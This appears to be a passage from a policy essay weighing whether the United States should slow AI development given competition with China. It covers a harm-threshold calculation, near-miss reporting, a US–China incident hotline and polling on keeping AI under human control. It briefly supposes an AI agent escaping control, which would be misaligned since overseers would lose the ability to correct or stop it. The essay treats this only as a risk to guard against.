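The Trump administration's main objection is that a slowdown would help China. According to Axios, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued in September that the United States can't pause because China won't. He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead on AI.

This raises the action threshold in two ways. Falling behind China is a further harm from a slowdown. A slowdown also prevents less harm if a Chinese company builds the same dangerous system a few months later. In the example of a delay that leads to 10 million deaths, suppose China carries on and the delay reduces the chance of the larger catastrophe by only a tenth instead of a half. The threshold then rises from 2% to 10%, even before counting any strategic harm from falling behind.

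Bessent's objection is therefore a serious argument against a long American pause, but a much weaker one against reporting near misses or letting evaluators into laboratories, which take little time and make American companies safer whatever China does. If staying ahead were all that mattered, no level of danger could justify slowing down. Reasoning that way is the same mistake as letting a tiny chance of extinction outweigh everything else.

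China also might not refuse every limit. Veiga reported that its leader, Xi Jinping, warned in July of the need to keep AI from escaping human control. In his November essay, Amodei welcomes White House steps towards a hotline the two countries could use to report AI incidents to each other. A hotline can't verify a slowdown, but it might stop one government from mistaking an escaped AI agent for an attack by the other. Amodei also wants the US to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, which would preserve some of the American lead that a slowdown would otherwise use up.

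Unlike Bessent, American voters put controlling AI ahead of competing with China. In an October poll, about 8 in 10 adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half thought the same about competing with China, according to AP's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). The poll doesn't show how dangerous either risk is, but it suggests that voters would tolerate some delay.
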